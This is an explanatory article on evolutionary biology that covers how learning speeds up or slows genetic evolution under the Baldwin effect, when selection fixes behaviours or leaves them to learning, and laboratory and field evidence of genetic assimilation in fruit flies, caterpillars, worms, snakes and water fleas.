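In one version, learning moved every individual the same distance up the slope. This slowed evolution everywhere on the S-shaped curve. On the lower part, where the curve steepens, individuals that start higher gain more fitness from learning in absolute terms, but they gain less in proportion to the fitness they would have without it. In general, this kind of learning speeds up evolution only where the logarithm of fitness gets steeper towards the optimum, which doesn't happen anywhere on the S-shaped curve.

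In another version, individuals with better genotypes also learned more. The ratio then rose up to a genotype value of 0.14 and fell beyond it, so learning should have sped up evolution at first and then slowed it. The simulation roughly matched this prediction, but the learners' lead over the non-learners peaked in generation 159, before the learners' mean genotype reached 0.14 in generation 184. The criterion is exact for the next generation but only approximate over a hundred generations, because it compares populations with the same genotypes, and by then the learners' genotypes differed from the non-learners'.

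The timing of learning also matters. Paenke and colleagues (2006) found that if every genotype follows the same learning curve, learning later weakens learning's effect on the speed of evolution but doesn't reverse it, because individuals have less of their lives left to benefit. But if individuals with better genes learn earlier, learning can speed up evolution even when it eventually multiplies everyone's fitness by the same factor.

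Fruit flies in a selection experiment showed both outcomes, depending on which fruit the experimenters favoured.

### Ancel's case against a general speed-up

Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, named the claim that plasticity speeds up evolution towards a target phenotype the "Baldwin expediting effect", to distinguish it from older readings of Baldwin. She objected that the models supporting this claim rely on an extreme assumption, the needle-in-a-haystack landscape, where one phenotype has high fitness and all the others are equally bad. A speed-up on such a landscape is no reason to expect one in general.

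Her point also holds if, instead of learning, each individual's phenotype varies at random around the value its genes specify, with variance v. On the smooth hill used above, averaging over this variation changes the slope of log fitness from −x to −x/(1 + v), which slows evolution. If v is 1, selection is half as strong. On the flat plain, the same variation speeds up evolution because it spreads the benefit of the sharp peak to neighbouring genotypes, creating a slope.

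Part of the disagreement is about what evolution is supposed to reach, so the claim that learning "speeds up evolution" is incomplete without a stated endpoint. In a review of this work, Morgan (2020) distinguished the time it takes for good phenotypes to appear from the time it takes for genes to fix them. Plasticity can shorten the first and, through the hiding effect, lengthen the second. Consistent with this, learners in Fontanari and Santos's long runs of the 1987 model found the right wiring early, but it took thousands of generations to become innate.

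Ancel's argument seems right within limits. The criterion supports it on smooth hills, and nobody has shown that landscapes in nature usually resemble the needle. The argument does not rule out a speed-up on landscapes with several peaks, where a population can be stuck for reasons unrelated to the steepness of its hill.

### Crossing from one peak to a higher one

Selection tends to hold a population on a low fitness peak even when a higher one is nearby. Borenstein, Meilijson and Ruppin (2006), in *The effect of phenotypic plasticity on evolution in multipeaked fitness landscapes*, modelled the escape from such a peak as a random walk along a line of genotypes, biased towards fitter ones. The time to escape depended on the "drawdown", the drop in fitness from the low peak to the bottom of the next valley. Several forms of learning reduced the drawdown, so on average the walk reached the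 highest peak sooner.

The hiding effect helps a population leave a low fitness peak. If learning makes genotypes around that peak perform alike, it weakens the selection that keeps the population there. Paenke and colleagues noted a weakness of the model, which is that it represents a whole population as one point on a line. The model also does not cover landscapes with a single peak.

Mills and Watson, in *On Crossing Fitness Valleys with the Baldwin Effect*, simulated a full population in which each genotype was a string of 20 ones and zeros. One string had a fitness of 10, another five changes away had a fitness of 100, and all the rest had a fitness of 1. A learner tried 1,024 behaviours in its life. Each behaviour was a copy of the learner's genotype in which every position had a one in ten chance of flipping. The learner always used the best behaviour it had found so far, and its fitness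 was its average performance over its life.

By their formula, a learner's expected fitness at successive steps along the direct route from the low peak to the high one is about 10.0, 10.2, 13, 50, 93 and 99. A non-learner's is 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100. Learning removes the valley, so selection favours movement toward the high peak from the first step.

Mills and Watson started 200 individuals on the low peak. The learners' most common genotype reached the high peak after 13.3 generations on average, while non-learners took at least 2,382 generations to find it. Even at the mutation rate best suited to making the jump, non-learners would need about 380 generations, and a rate that high would stop them from staying on the peak.

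Learning looks much worse if trials are counted instead of generations. The learners used about 2.7 million trials, and the non-learners fewer than 500,000 organisms. The number of trials needed also grows exponentially with the length of the string. For animals, whose generation time is roughly fixed, the number of generations is probably the better measure. An engineer for whom every trial takes the same amount of resources would do better without learning in this case.

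Keeping the best behaviour was essential. When individuals instead varied at random and received the average fitness of everything they tried, the two peaks widened only slightly and the valley remained.

The learners in this model kept their full plasticity throughout. Mills and Watson argued that if selection had made them less plastic on the low peak, they could not have found the high one. This problem could not arise in the 1987 model because it has only one peak, so a correct allele never has to change. With two peaks, selection on the lower one favours fixing all 20 positions, including the five that must change to reach the higher one. A behaviour that has become fully innate may therefore be harder to improve later.

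### Plasticity first, assimilation later

So far the ability to learn has stayed constant while other genes evolved. The American biologist Russell Lande let plasticity itself evolve in *Adaptation to an Extraordinary Environment by Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity and Genetic Assimilation* (2009). In his model, an individual's phenotype is

z = a + bε,

where ε is the state of the environment while the individual develops, a is the phenotype it would have in the usual environment (ε = 0), and b measures how strongly it responds. Both a and b vary genetically. Then the environment jumps to a new average δ, far outside its usual range, and the best phenotype changes with it.

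The phenotype jumps part of the way at once, because individuals already respond to the environment. Selection then acts on both a and b. If β is the strength of selection on the phenotype, and G_a and G_b are the genetic variances of a and b, one generation adds G_a β to the average phenotype through a and δ²G_b β through b. Plasticity rises quickly because of the δ² factor. If G_a is 1 and G_b is 0.1, changes in b supply 9% of the evolutionary response after a shift of 1, and 71% after a shift of 5.

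If the shift is still 5 but the best phenotype is now 10, a population that starts with a = 0 and b = 1 immediately reaches a phenotype of 5. It covers the remaining distance fairly quickly, mostly because b rises to about 1.7, while a rises to about 1.4.

Selection on the average phenotype then nearly stops, but the environment still fluctuates around its new average. Individuals develop before selection acts on them, and conditions may change in between, so a strongly plastic individual overreacts to signals that are only partly reliable. Selection slowly lowers b again, and a rises to compensate. If the best long-run value of b is still 1, a ends at 5, so a descendant raised in the old environment would develop a phenotype of 5 instead of 0. This partial genetic assimilation results from the unreliability of the signals, even though plasticity does not otherwise reduce fitness.

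The quick first phase depends on the shift being large and on heritable differences in plasticity. The biologist Scheiner and his co-authors also found that plasticity can be important in responding to a changed environment, but its effect depends strongly on how the environment changes.

### When the environment keeps changing back

Lande's population moves once to a new environment and stays there. In *How learning can change the course of evolution*, Aguilar, Bennati and Helbing (2019) simulated foragers in an environment that alternates between two seasons, with a different type of food more plentiful in each. Every forager inherits an "aptitude" between 0 and 1. Foragers at either extreme specialise in one food, and those in the middle are mediocre at both. Learners start with the skill their aptitude gives them and improve at whichever food they succeed in getting.

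Foragers that could learn only which actions to take evolved a suitable aptitude faster than non-learners, but those that could also improve their skill evolved it more slowly than non-learners.

Learning also changed the result. When seasons were short, non-learners split into two groups of specialists, each about half of the population, while learners evolved intermediate aptitudes. Each learner still learned to specialise in the food of the season, and selection favoured a genotype from which it could learn either speciality. When seasons were long, the learners' aptitude instead followed the food that was abundant at the time.

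Aguilar and colleagues explained this with a simple formula. If both foods are equally common over the year and success is the square of skill, a non-learner's fitness is 0.5 at either extreme of aptitude and 0.25 in the middle. If learning can add up to 0.5 to skill in either food, with a maximum skill of 1, the forager in the middle can become perfect at both and has a fitness of 1. A specialist is still perfect at one food but reaches a skill of only 0.5 in the other, for a fitness of 0.625. Any fixed fitness penalty for learning lowers both figures equally. With less learning, the best aptitudes lie between the middle and the extremes. They are 0.3 and 0.7 if learning adds at most 0.3.

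This fits the earlier criterion, in which learning adds g′/g to the slope of log fitness. Usually this term only makes the slope steeper or gentler. Here it is larger than the original slope and opposite in sign, so it reverses the direction of selection.

The authors coined the term "Baldwin veering effect" for the result because they defined the Baldwin effect as evolution towards the learned phenotype. Under the wider definition, in which learning changes which genotypes selection favours, the result is another form of the Baldwin effect. The model has only two foods and one inherited number for skill, and the formula treats learning as instantaneous. Aguilar and colleagues did not establish whether the intermediate foragers did better because they adapted faster after each change of season or because their food supply was steadier.

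| Condition | Predicted effect of learning |
|---|---|
| Learning multiplies everyone's fitness by the same factor | No change in speed |
| Learning adds the same amount to everyone's fitness | Slower genetic change |
| Smooth hill; learning closes a fixed share of the distance to the optimum | Slower genetic change |
| Flat plain with one peak; nearer genotypes are likelier to learn the peak behaviour | Faster approach, but weaker selection for the last step |
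| S-shaped hill; better genotypes also learn more | Faster at first, then slower |
| Two peaks; enough trials in a lifetime to bridge the valley | Faster move to the higher peak, if plasticity persists |
| Large, lasting shift in the environment; plasticity varies genetically | Plasticity rises quickly, then assimilation follows slowly |
| Short alternating seasons; learning can cover both | Intermediate genotypes replace specialists |

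## Which behaviours should selection fix, and which should it leave to learning?

Selection should fix a behaviour if the same response stays correct from one generation to the next. It should leave the behaviour to learning if the correct response changes between generations but stays the same long enough within a lifetime for individuals to discover it. The more time, energy or risk learning involves, the more selection favours fixing the behaviour, but some behaviours stay learned because genes cannot easily specify them.

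### Two kinds of predictability

An environment can change too fast for learning to help. If the poisonous berries on the island changed colour every day, what a rodent learned by falling ill on Monday would be false by Tuesday. The usual view that instinct suits a constant environment and learning a changing one is therefore incomplete.

The behavioural ecologist David Stephens dealt with this in 1991 by separating predictability between generations from predictability within one. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his conclusion that learning is an advantage where events change between generations but are regular within a generation.

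If the poisonous colour changes only between generations, a rodent can learn it when young and rely on that for the rest of its life. If the colour changes daily, the best a rodent can do is avoid whichever colour is poisonous more often, and it could do that from birth.

In a model by Eliassen (2009), the conditions that made learning efficient only partly matched those that made it valuable. The model compared foragers that learn how good their habitat is with foragers that follow fixed rules and foragers that have perfect information. Learning was most efficient when food patches gave reliable estimates of their quality, when little changed over time and when patches differed little from each other. But a forager gains little from learning about patches that are all much the same.

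### A break-even rule

Let p be the share of occasions on which the innate response is right, q the share on which the learned response is right, and c the cost of learning in the same units. Selection should fix the behaviour if

p > q − c.

Suppose the learned response is right 95% of the time, but having to learn it reduces fitness by the same amount as ten extra mistakes in every hundred choices. Learning then gives the same fitness as an innate response that is right 85% of the time. If the actual innate response is right 80% of the time, selection should favour learning. If it is right 90% of the time, selection should fix it, even though it makes twice as many mistakes as the learned response.

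McLinn and Stephens, in *What makes information valuable*, derived a rule of this kind for experiments with captive blue jays. An animal can either always choose the option that is most often correct or follow a signal. Their model predicts that it will follow the signal when the signal's reliability exceeds the certainty of the environment, meaning how often that option is correct. This is the rule above with a cost of zero. They added the cost of the signal in *An experimental analysis of receiver economics*.

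The disadvantage of learning depends partly on how often an animal uses what it learns. Suppose a learner is right half of the time while it is learning and 95% of the time afterwards. If learning takes up 22% of its lifetime choices, it is right about 85% of the time overall. An innate response that is right 90% of the time does better if learning takes up more than about 11% of the choices. A response that an animal uses only a few times in its life should therefore be innate, unless the innate response would be little better than a guess.

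The rule also depends on what "right 80% of the time" means. If the innate response fails on one berry in five, every rodent has much the same mixture of successes and failures, but if it fails in one generation out of five, the whole population suffers at once. Suppose each rodent with the innate response leaves two surviving offspring in a good generation and an average of half an offspring in a bad one. Its average is 1.7, but over eight good generations and two bad ones its line multiplies by 2^8 × 0.5^2 = 64. Learners that leave only 1.6 offspring in every generation multiply by about 110 over the same period. Failures shared by a whole generation therefore reduce long-term growth more than the simple average suggests. The same applies to learners if misleading experience affects a whole generation at once.

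The theory has some direct support. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, bred fruit flies for 30 generations while varying how reliable their experience was and how fixed the best action was, and found that the combination determined whether learning evolved. Applying the theory to wild species is much harder. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, point out that comparisons between species rest on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable, and that the definition of "change" varies between models.

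### What learning costs

An animal can be at a disadvantage until it has learned the right behaviour. Mayley contrasted a bird that eats a bad-tasting berry, which hardly matters, with an animal that learns about precipices by falling down one. Turney's example is self-defence, because an animal is easier to kill before it has mastered the skill. An animal also loses opportunities while it samples options, because it is not using the best one. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, argue that predictions of when learning should evolve ought to include these lost opportunities.

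Learning also requires nervous tissue, which uses a lot of energy. Kawecki notes in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that the human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and up to half in infants. Animals use energy to grow and maintain this tissue whether or not they learn anything in particular, and they may use more each time they store or replace a memory.

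Researchers have measured several of these disadvantages of learning in fruit flies. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, let flies lay eggs on two jellies, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one jelly also contained bitter quinine. The researchers then offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter fruit every generation so that selection would not consistently favour a fixed preference for either one. Within about two dozen generations, the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer than unselected flies.

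High-learning flies were also worse at competing for food as larvae. The experimenters put eggs from each population into vials with eggs of a white-eyed strain and too little food for all of them. Unselected flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, and high-learning flies only about 55% in theirs. Crosses between the high-learning populations ruled out inbreeding as the cause, which was a possibility because selection leaves fewer parents.

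High-learning females also had lives 15% shorter than those of unselected females, and males' lives were 10% shorter. Kawecki thinks this matters little in nature, where flies rarely reach old age. Both trade-offs also appeared in reverse: populations bred to age slowly or to grow on very poor food became worse learners. But with plenty of food, the high-learning flies developed as fast, grew as large and laid as many eggs when young as unselected flies, and experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasites.

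In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested whether using the ability to learn harms flies. They put 50 males and 50 females from each of five high-learning and five unselected lines into a separate cage for each line. Over 24 days, with little food overnight, the flies had to learn to avoid food containing quinine, which was pineapple one day and orange the next. Matching cages had the same routine without quinine. From about day 12, the high-learning flies that had to keep learning laid fewer and fewer eggs relative to their relatives that did not. The unselected flies showed no such decline, so quinine alone is an unlikely explanation. The number of flies still alive at the end did not differ.

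This evidence is weaker than that from larvae. When the researchers tested the five high-learning lines separately, the decline was statistically clear in only two. By the last six days, egg-laying had fallen most in the lines that still learned well, which would make sense if learning and eggs drew on the same limited resources. But the researchers had no direct evidence that energy had moved from one to the other. They also suggested that conflicting memories had made both fruits seem unsuitable, so the flies held their eggs back. That would explain why learning and egg-laying began to decline together, but if it were right, the lines with the worst learning would also have laid the fewest eggs, and the opposite happened.

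These figures are hard to apply to the break-even rule. The high-learning flies were also better at linking an odour with a mechanical shock, a task nobody had selected them for, so selection seems to have improved a fairly general ability. If so, a fly born avoiding one fruit would still need the same nervous system to learn about everything else, and would save only the errors, time and energy involved in learning to avoid that fruit. The larval figures measure what a fly loses by being a better learner, which is probably much more than it would save if one behaviour were innate.

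### Mayley's two conditions

Mayley's two conditions for assimilation are a cost of learning and neighbourhood correlation, the tendency of similar behaviours to come from similar genotypes. Suppose an animal with genotype i is born with behaviour I and learns behaviour J. Its fitness is

F(i) = f(J) − C(I, J),

where f(J) is the fitness of an animal born with J, and C(I, J) is the cost of getting from I to J. With no cost, everyone who can learn J is equally fit. If there is a cost and it shrinks as I approaches J, selection moves the population towards genotypes that produce J from birth.

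Mayley tested this with 100 simulated individuals, each with a genotype of 20 ones and zeros. At first, the behaviour was a copy of the genotype, and fitness was the number of 1s in it. A learner could improve one position during its life. When learning carried no penalty, the population reached the best behaviour sooner than one without learning, but most individuals still learned the last position. He calculated that mutation alone would leave about 18% of them with the full behaviour from birth. When learning carried a penalty of half a point out of 20, about 90% were born with it, and the rest were new mutants.

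The size of the penalty mattered little because Mayley chose parents by rank. An individual that scored 19.5 ranked just as far below one that scored 20 as it would have with a score of 19.99, so even a tiny penalty would have worked. In the 1987 model, the number of offspring depended on the fitness scores themselves, and the differences in fitness were too small to stop the last question marks from drifting.

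For the second condition, Mayley changed how genotypes produced behaviour. If a genotype had an even number of 1s, the behaviour was still a copy of it. If the number was odd, every position in the behaviour was reversed. In a version with four positions, genotype 1000 produces behaviour 0111, and an individual with that genotype has to learn only one position to reach 1111. But the genotype that produces 1111 from birth is 1111, which is three mutations away. The first of those mutations might give 1100, which produces 1100, and learning one more position gives at most three 1s. With 20 positions, a single mutation takes a learner from a perfect score to three at most, before any penalty.

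In this version the population never found the best behaviour, with or without learning, and a penalty for learning made no useful difference. Mayley deliberately built the worst case and allowed at most one mutation in each child. He acknowledged that the obstacle would be smaller if genes could also recombine. Real genomes presumably lie somewhere between his two versions, and where they lie may vary by behaviour.

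### Behaviours that genes cannot easily specify

Even if the correct response never changes and learning it is demanding, a behaviour may stay learned because it contains too much detail for genes to specify. Mayley found it very hard to imagine genes specifying all of English at birth, for example, even if everyone had always spoken it. He thought it would be better for people to inherit a tendency to acquire a structured language and learn the details.

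Weak selection is one reason. Suppose the island's rodents have to learn 1,000 landmarks that never move, and learning them all lowers fitness by 5%. A mutation that made one landmark innate would raise fitness by about 0.005%. In a population of 1,000, 2sN from Harvey's rule is then 0.1, so whether the mutation spread would depend mostly on chance. Hundreds of such mutations might have to become fixed before fitness rose much, and other mutations would keep damaging the ones already fixed. A single gene that made the rodents learn all landmarks slightly faster could raise fitness more in one step.

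Often the details also change between generations, so both reasons apply. Kawecki mentions Clark's nutcracker, a bird that can remember several thousand places where it has stored food for the winter. A chick could benefit from inheriting a good memory for places and an urge to hide seeds, but not from inheriting its mother's memory of where she hid hers, because the stores will be elsewhere when it needs them.

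### Fixing part of a behaviour

In partial assimilation, selection fixes a bias, a motive or a readiness to learn, and leaves the rest of the behaviour to learning. Rats easily learn to associate stomach illness with a taste, but not with a light or a sound. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* gives this as an example of prepared learning, in which animals learn some associations more readily than others. *Origins of Knowledge* adds that rats associate electric shocks more easily with sights and sounds than with tastes.

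Predictability explains this division well. Bad food has caused stomach illness throughout the history of rats, so a rat can safely be born ready to connect illness with taste. Which foods are bad varies from place to place, so the rat has to learn that. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested a model of this readiness by breeding fruit flies.

Motives can work in the same way. Turney points out that no animal could pursue reproductive success directly, because it cannot work out how each action will affect that success. Animals instead have simpler goals, such as finding sweet and fatty food, which serve them well only in suitable surroundings. The taste for sugar can be innate while the animal learns where to find it. Frankenhuis (2019) describes a similar division between what is innate and what is learned in sticklebacks. Natural selection has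 produced learning mechanisms that make these fish try different ways of handling food and continue with those that work best.

A bias can also be worth fixing when a complete behaviour is not, because experience can overrule it. Suppose a rodent normally needs three illnesses before it avoids red berries, and an inborn bias reduces that to one. In years when the berries are poisonous, the bias saves two illnesses. In years when they are harmless, it makes the rodent miss two meals before it eats them freely. If an illness does ten times as much harm as a missed meal, the bias does more good than harm as long as the berries are poisonous in more than one year out of eleven. Applying the break-even rule by counting right and wrong answers would give a different result, because it would give both kinds of error the same weight.

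However, the bias must not be so strong that it prevents learning. Kawecki notes that an animal with a strong inborn preference for the worse of two foods is unlikely to try the other, so it may never learn that the other is better. In Turney's terms, a strong bias speeds up learning if it is correct, but takes more evidence to correct if it is wrong.

The biologists Eytan Avital and Eva Jablonka proposed that partial assimilation could also make behaviour more complex, because once one step is innate, an animal can use the time saved to learn a new one. A young bird might have 60 days to learn how to build a nest, and need 20 days for each of three steps. If selection makes the first step innate, the bird has 20 days to learn a fourth. If the fourth step improves the nest, selection can favour birds that learn it, and may later make the second step innate too. After many generations the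 birds build a far more elaborate nest, though each still spends 60 days learning.

For this to happen, genes must be able to specify one step without disrupting the others, and the fixed step must remain correct as new ones follow it. A lack of time or memory must also be what stops the bird from learning more. The fly experiments suggest that better learning has drawbacks, but they did not test whether an animal born with one behaviour then learns another.

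## Has a trait first induced by the environment been seen to become genetically fixed?

Yes, this has been seen in the laboratory. Waddington and several later experimenters bred fruit flies until a trait that had needed heat or ether to develop appeared without it, in each case within about 30 generations. Biologists have found wild populations that look like the result of such a process, but nobody has watched the process from start to finish in the wild. All these traits are bodily features, such as wing veins and colours, rather than learned behaviours.

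### Flies with a missing vein

A fruit fly's wing has a few long veins joined by short crossveins. Waddington kept pupae of a wild Edinburgh strain, 17 to 23 hours old, at 40 °C for four hours. About a third of the 2,213 adults had a gap in the rear crossvein or no rear crossvein. He called these flies crossveinless. Without the heat, no fly of the strain had the defect.

He then started two lines and heated the pupae in every generation. In the upward line he bred only from crossveinless flies, and in the downward line only from normal ones. From the fifth generation he heated the pupae when they were 21 to 23 hours old, the most sensitive age, which probably explains why the response jumped in both lines then.

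| Generation | Crossveinless after heat, upward line | Crossveinless after heat, downward line | Crossveinless without heat, upward line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 34% | none found |
| 10 | 71% | 24% | none found |
| 14 | 79% | 8% | a few flies |
| 16 | 85% | 7% | 1–2% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% | – |

Waddington could not explain why the downward line partly recovered after generation 16.

In that generation Waddington began mating unheated crossveinless flies with each other, and he went on selecting among their descendants at ordinary temperatures. Four of the resulting lines were 67%, 68%, 87% and 95% crossveinless at 25 °C with no heat shock. At 18 °C they were 99% or 100% crossveinless, which is odd for a trait that heat first produced, but he saw no reason why a brief shock and a mild difference in temperature should act in the same direction.

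Waddington picked the missing vein arbitrarily from several defects that the heat shock produced, and he expected selection for one of the others to have worked just as well. The heat did not cause a useful inherited change, and he had no reason to think that a missing vein helps a fly survive heat.

His crosses between lines suggested that many genes affected the trait, with a strong contribution from the X chromosome. They gave little evidence of the single-gene trigger he had proposed in 1942.

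### Flies with four wings

In a 1956 experiment, Waddington exposed fly embryos to ether vapour. Some survivors developed a "bithorax" body, in which the halteres, the small balancing organs behind the wings, grew into something like a second pair of wings. He bred from these flies and repeated the treatment in each generation. Gowri and Monteiro (2021), in *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*, report that the trait appeared in untreated flies in fewer than 30 generations. Nanjundiah (2010), in *C H Waddington, Canalisation and Genetic Assimilation*, puts the figure at about 15.

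The parents in such experiments have themselves been treated, which might have altered what they passed on. Nanjundiah describes a version that avoids this problem. Waddington divided the offspring of each family into two sets and treated only one. He used the results to choose which families to breed from, but bred only from their untreated offspring. The trait still became hereditary. Cattle breeders do something similar when they choose a bull because his sisters give a lot of milk.

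Geneticists who repeated the ether treatment in 1996 raised the share of affected flies from 13% to about 45% in eight generations. Variants of *Ultrabithorax*, a gene that helps determine what each body segment becomes, spread at the same time. The frequency of one marker in the gene rose from 39% to 87%.

The original bithorax stock may have relied on a new mutation as well as existing variants. Waddington (1957), in *The genetic basis of the 'Assimilated Bithorax' stock*, traced the trait partly to genes on all the chromosomes and partly to a recessive condition on the X chromosome, which acted through the mother. He thought this condition might have been a new mutation, though a very few flies could have carried it from the start. The condition did not make offspring more likely to respond to ether, so selection among treated flies would probably not have favoured it until it produced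 the trait by itself.

### How selection can make the trigger unnecessary

In the usual explanation, each fly has a certain amount of some factor, set by its genes and by chance differences in development, and the crossvein fails to form if that amount reaches a threshold. *Evolution of genetic assimilation*, a diagram of the crossveinless case, represents the heat shock as lowering this threshold. At first no fly reaches the normal threshold, but some reach the lowered one. Breeding from them raises the average amount in the next generation, partly by combining variants from different flies. After enough generations, some flies reach the normal threshold and lack the crossvein even without the heat shock.

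Waddington's numbers allow a rough estimate of how far heat lowered the threshold, if the flies' underlying tendency to be crossveinless follows a bell curve whose spread stays the same. In generation 16, 85% of heated flies were crossveinless, so the average fly was about 1.0 standard deviation above the lowered threshold. About 1.5% of unheated flies were crossveinless, so the average fly was 2.2 standard deviations below the normal threshold. The heat therefore lowered the threshold by about 3.2 standard deviations. In the first generation, the average fly was 0.4 standard deviations below the lowered threshold and so 3.6 below the normal one. At that distance, only about one unheated fly in 7,000 would have been crossveinless. This figure is uncertain because the age of the heated pupae changed, but it shows how a trait can seem absent from a strain that already has the genes for it.

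A breeder would have had almost nothing to select without the heat, which made a third of the flies show the trait. Those flies tended to have more of the relevant genetic variants. Learning also gave selection something to act on in the island's rodents, because it made a faint inborn dislike of the berries useful.

The hiding effect also occurred in Waddington's experiment. By generation 20, heat made 98% of the upward line crossveinless, so nearly every fly could be a parent, whether it was barely over the lowered threshold or far above it. To get lines that were mostly crossveinless without heat, Waddington had to breed from unheated flies.

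Waddington considered the threshold account a simplified version of his own. He thought selection also canalized the new trait, so that it developed reliably under varied conditions. Marzec concluded in *Reexamining Waddington* that assimilation requires neither canalization nor new mutations.

### Did the variants exist before the heat?

Waddington gave several reasons for thinking that selection had acted on existing genetic differences rather than new mutations. Selection worked from the first generations, so there must have been genetic differences to select. The lines ended up differing in many genes, which would otherwise have required many new mutations. His populations were also large, so a mutation that arose in one fly could hardly have spread through them in so few generations. In a later book, quoted in Noble's *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics*, Waddington added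 that attempts to start from inbred lines had been "quite unsuccessful". Inbred flies are nearly identical genetically, so selection should have little to act on.

In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) tested this by sequencing DNA. They used the same heat shock but selected for extra wing veins, starting with four inbred lines and a population made by mixing them. In the mixed population, the extra veins persisted without heat from the eighth generation, and after further selection without heat, every fly eventually had them.

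Two of the inbred lines died out after three generations of heat. A third, D208, never assimilated the trait. The fourth, D907, did assimilate it, which was surprising for an inbred line. Sequencing then showed that D907 had 3.9 times as much genetic variation as D208. Some of its flies carried a long section of one chromosome in reverse order. Reversed and normal versions rarely exchange genes, so inbreeding had not made the flies alike in that section.

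The same variant spread in every line that evolved extra veins. It was a piece of mobile DNA, a sequence that can copy itself into new places in the genome, inserted in the gene *Cad96Ca*. The gene was less active in these lines, and reducing its activity in other flies also produced extra veins. Selection spread the insertion, but the heat did not create it, because it was already present in the starting populations.

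Selection also worked without heat, in both the mixed population and D907. Heat was therefore unnecessary for this trait, presumably because a few flies had extra veins anyway. It still had some influence in the mixed population, where the variants that spread with heat were partly different from those that spread without it. Sabarís and colleagues ran the D907 selection only once, so that result is less certain.

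### Variation that Hsp90 keeps hidden

Hsp90, a protein that binds to other proteins when they are unstable, may help keep existing genetic variants from showing. *Genetic assimilation, robustness and plasticity are key processes in the development* (Nijhout, 2025) describes the main experiment, which Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist published in 1998. They found that fruit flies developed a wide range of abnormalities when Hsp90 was defective or blocked by a drug. Rutherford and Lindquist proposed that Hsp90 masks the effects of many mutations, which accumulate until stress or a fault in Hsp90 exposes them. When they bred from flies with particular abnormalities, some of these traits partly persisted in descendants with normal Hsp90.

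This is compatible with the threshold account, since impaired Hsp90 would act like the heat shock and lower the threshold. The 2025 experiment provides some support, because *Hsp83*, the fly gene for Hsp90, was less active in the D907 flies that had evolved extra veins, and flies with one defective copy of the gene also grew extra veins.

Hsp90 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nijhout points to many feedback systems that also hide genetic differences. In his model of one metabolic network, a mutation can reduce an enzyme's activity to 70% of normal with little effect on the output. The same mutation has a larger effect when a shortage of vitamin B12 disrupts the feedback.

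### New mutations caused by stress

Laura Fanti, Lucia Piacentini and colleagues challenged the older explanation in 2017. According to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes, they heated the pupae of wild flies over successive generations until abnormal adults emerged, then examined the DNA behind four of the abnormalities. They found new mutations, including small deletions and pieces of mobile DNA that the heat had caused to move.

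Sabarís and colleagues looked for the same thing but did not find it. Flies from the heated lines had about as many new insertions of mobile DNA as flies from the other lines. No new insertion had spread to half of any assimilated population, and only eight had passed 10%. None of those eight was in the coding part of a gene or near a gene whose activity had changed. The researchers could not exclude a combined effect of many very rare insertions.

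Both results may be right, because the experiments differed. Fanti and colleagues waited for abnormalities to appear, which gave rare new mutations time to arise. Waddington selected a defect that a third of his flies developed after the first heat shock, too many for new mutations to plausibly explain. Even where heat causes mutations, this is not Lamarckian inheritance, because the mutations are random and selection still has to spread them.

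### Caterpillars and worms

Tobacco hornworm caterpillars are normally green, but one mutant strain is black. Yuichiro Suzuki and Nijhout reported in 2006 that a heat shock during a short sensitive period gave mutant caterpillars colours from pure black to nearly normal green. They bred the greenest and the blackest separately. After 13 generations, one strain was black at every temperature. The other was green above 28.5 °C and black below it. (Nijhout's recent account describes the heat shock but then says that the selection used no temperature shock, so it is unclear on this point.)

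The heat-induced green colour did not become fixed in this experiment. Selection for it produced caterpillars that turned green at a moderately warm temperature, which is genetic accommodation, but the colour still depended on warmth. The black strain did lose its sensitivity to heat, but the mutants were already black without heat. Selection on an induced trait can therefore preserve or improve the response to the environment instead of removing it.

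The fly and caterpillar traits were not useful to the animals, but useful traits can also be assimilated. Gowri and Monteiro describe an experiment on a nematode worm, *Caenorhabditis remanei*, that survives a heat shock better if it was exposed to mild heat when young. After 10 generations of selection for this resistance, the worms withstood high heat without the early exposure.

### Did plasticity come first in the wild?

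A field biologist usually arrives after the event. If one population has a trait from birth and another develops it only in certain conditions, the first may have assimilated it, or the second may have evolved plasticity later. The American biologists Nicholas Levis and David Pfennig proposed four criteria in 2016 for deciding that plasticity came first:

1. The ancestors, or living relatives that resemble them, develop the trait or a rough form of it when they meet the new environment.
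2. That environment also reveals genetic differences among them that did not show before.
3. The control of the trait, its form or both have since changed in the population that evolved it.
4. The evolved trait works better than the rough form did.

Tiger snakes on Australian islands meet the first and third criteria fairly well. Island prey is often large, and a snake needs a big head to swallow it. On islands that snakes reached only decades ago, young snakes grow bigger heads if they eat large prey, whereas on islands where snakes have lived for thousands of years, they have big heads whatever they eat. But the recent colonists are not the ancestors of the old populations, and with only a few islands to compare, differences in prey or in the founding snakes could explain the difference in how their heads develop.

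In the mountain lakes of California, the water flea *Daphnia melanica* darkens in ultraviolet light, which protects it from the sun but makes it easier for fish to see. Water fleas in lakes that people stocked with trout in the twentieth century are now pale and darken much less in ultraviolet light than those in lakes without fish. The ancestral condition is unusually clear because the stocking was recent and fishless lakes remain nearby. It is less clear that plasticity helped the fleas adapt to trout. In bright water, it would have left them dark when the fish arrived, unless they moved to deeper, darker water. Selection may simply have removed a response that had become dangerous.

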